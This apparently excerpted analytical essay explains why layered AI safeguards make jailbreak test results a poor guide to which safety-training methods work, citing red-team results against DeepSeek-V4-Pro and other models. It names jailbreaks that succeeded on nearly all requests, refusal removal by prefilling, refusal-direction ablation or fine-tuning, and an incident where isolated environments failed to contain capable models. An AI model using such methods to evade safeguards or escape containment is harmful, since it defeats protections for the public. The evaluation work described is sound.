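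OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards as a series of layers, including model alignment, isolated computing environments, safeguards that block requests or answers, and monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors most internal and external uses of its models. A July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face had shown that isolated environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models. Some of these layers therefore guard against a misbehaving model and do little to stop a user with a jailbreak.

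### Why these results can't rank training methods

Even with complete access to a system, we might not be able to give a single figure for how much of its robustness comes from training. Suppose an attack always succeeds against a model with no safety training and no filter. Training alone cuts the success rate to 10%, and a filter alone cuts it to 5%. If the two fail independently, the attack succeeds 0.5% of the time against both. Training then lowers the success rate by 90 percentage points if added first, but by only 4.5 if added after the filter.

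Real layers don't fail independently. A disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the filter, which makes the combination weaker than calculated. But a filter may also force an attacker to use coded language that a well-trained model refuses to write.

To measure how much each layer contributes, a developer would have to switch the layers off one at a time and repeat the attacks, including new attacks designed for each reduced system. Outsiders can't do this with a proprietary model, and developers rarely publish their full training recipes. OpenAI has named deliberative alignment and safe completions as methods behind some of its models, but outsiders can't tell from the names what data was used, in what order the training was done, or what else went into the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's success in FAR.AI's test is therefore not evidence that either method beats adversarial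 training.

In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index with the same limitation. The index combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, and gives more weight to refusals. Its testers queried proprietary models through the makers' own services but ran open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on local computers without safety classifiers.

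Testing proprietary models through their services and open-weight models on their own realistically reflects what an attacker would face in each case. But proprietary models' scores can then include refusals by the service, which open-weight models' scores do not, so the two groups could score differently even if their training were equally good. Comparisons among open-weight models come closer to measuring training, although those models also differ in size, data and ability.

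### Models that have only their training

Outer layers protect an open-weight model only if whoever runs it adds them. A company that builds a product on such a model can add its own classifiers and monitor its users, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests, but someone who downloads the weights to cause harm won't. The only defence against that person is whatever the developer did before release, which the developer can't repair afterwards.

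FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 and found that it refused every plain harmful request (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). But three simple attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain, and the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming. One of the attacks was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged.

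The researchers used DeepSeek's official service, so any filters on that service also failed. But the result is weak evidence of what training can achieve, because DeepSeek had apparently not fixed even a publicly known attack. Methods such as MixAT, DAT and ASD have made smaller open-weight models far harder to break with prompts.

Other comparisons of open-weight and proprietary models disagree. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a new set of tests of models acting as agents. In the security company F5's August 2026 ranking, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), the open-weight models Nemotron-3 Ultra and Qwen3.5 scored 94.65 and 93.18, close to Claude Opus 5 at 94.68. Open-weight models can evidently do well on some security tests, but the scores may also be close because the attacks were too weak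 to separate the models.

Training against adversarial prompts also covers only part of the threat to an open-weight model. A person with the weights can supply the start of an answer, remove the refusal direction or fine-tune the refusals away. Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, and the Frontier Model Forum lists training-data filtering and unlearning among the common ways to do this. A jailbreak can't extract what a model never learned, but legitimate users also lose access to that knowledge.
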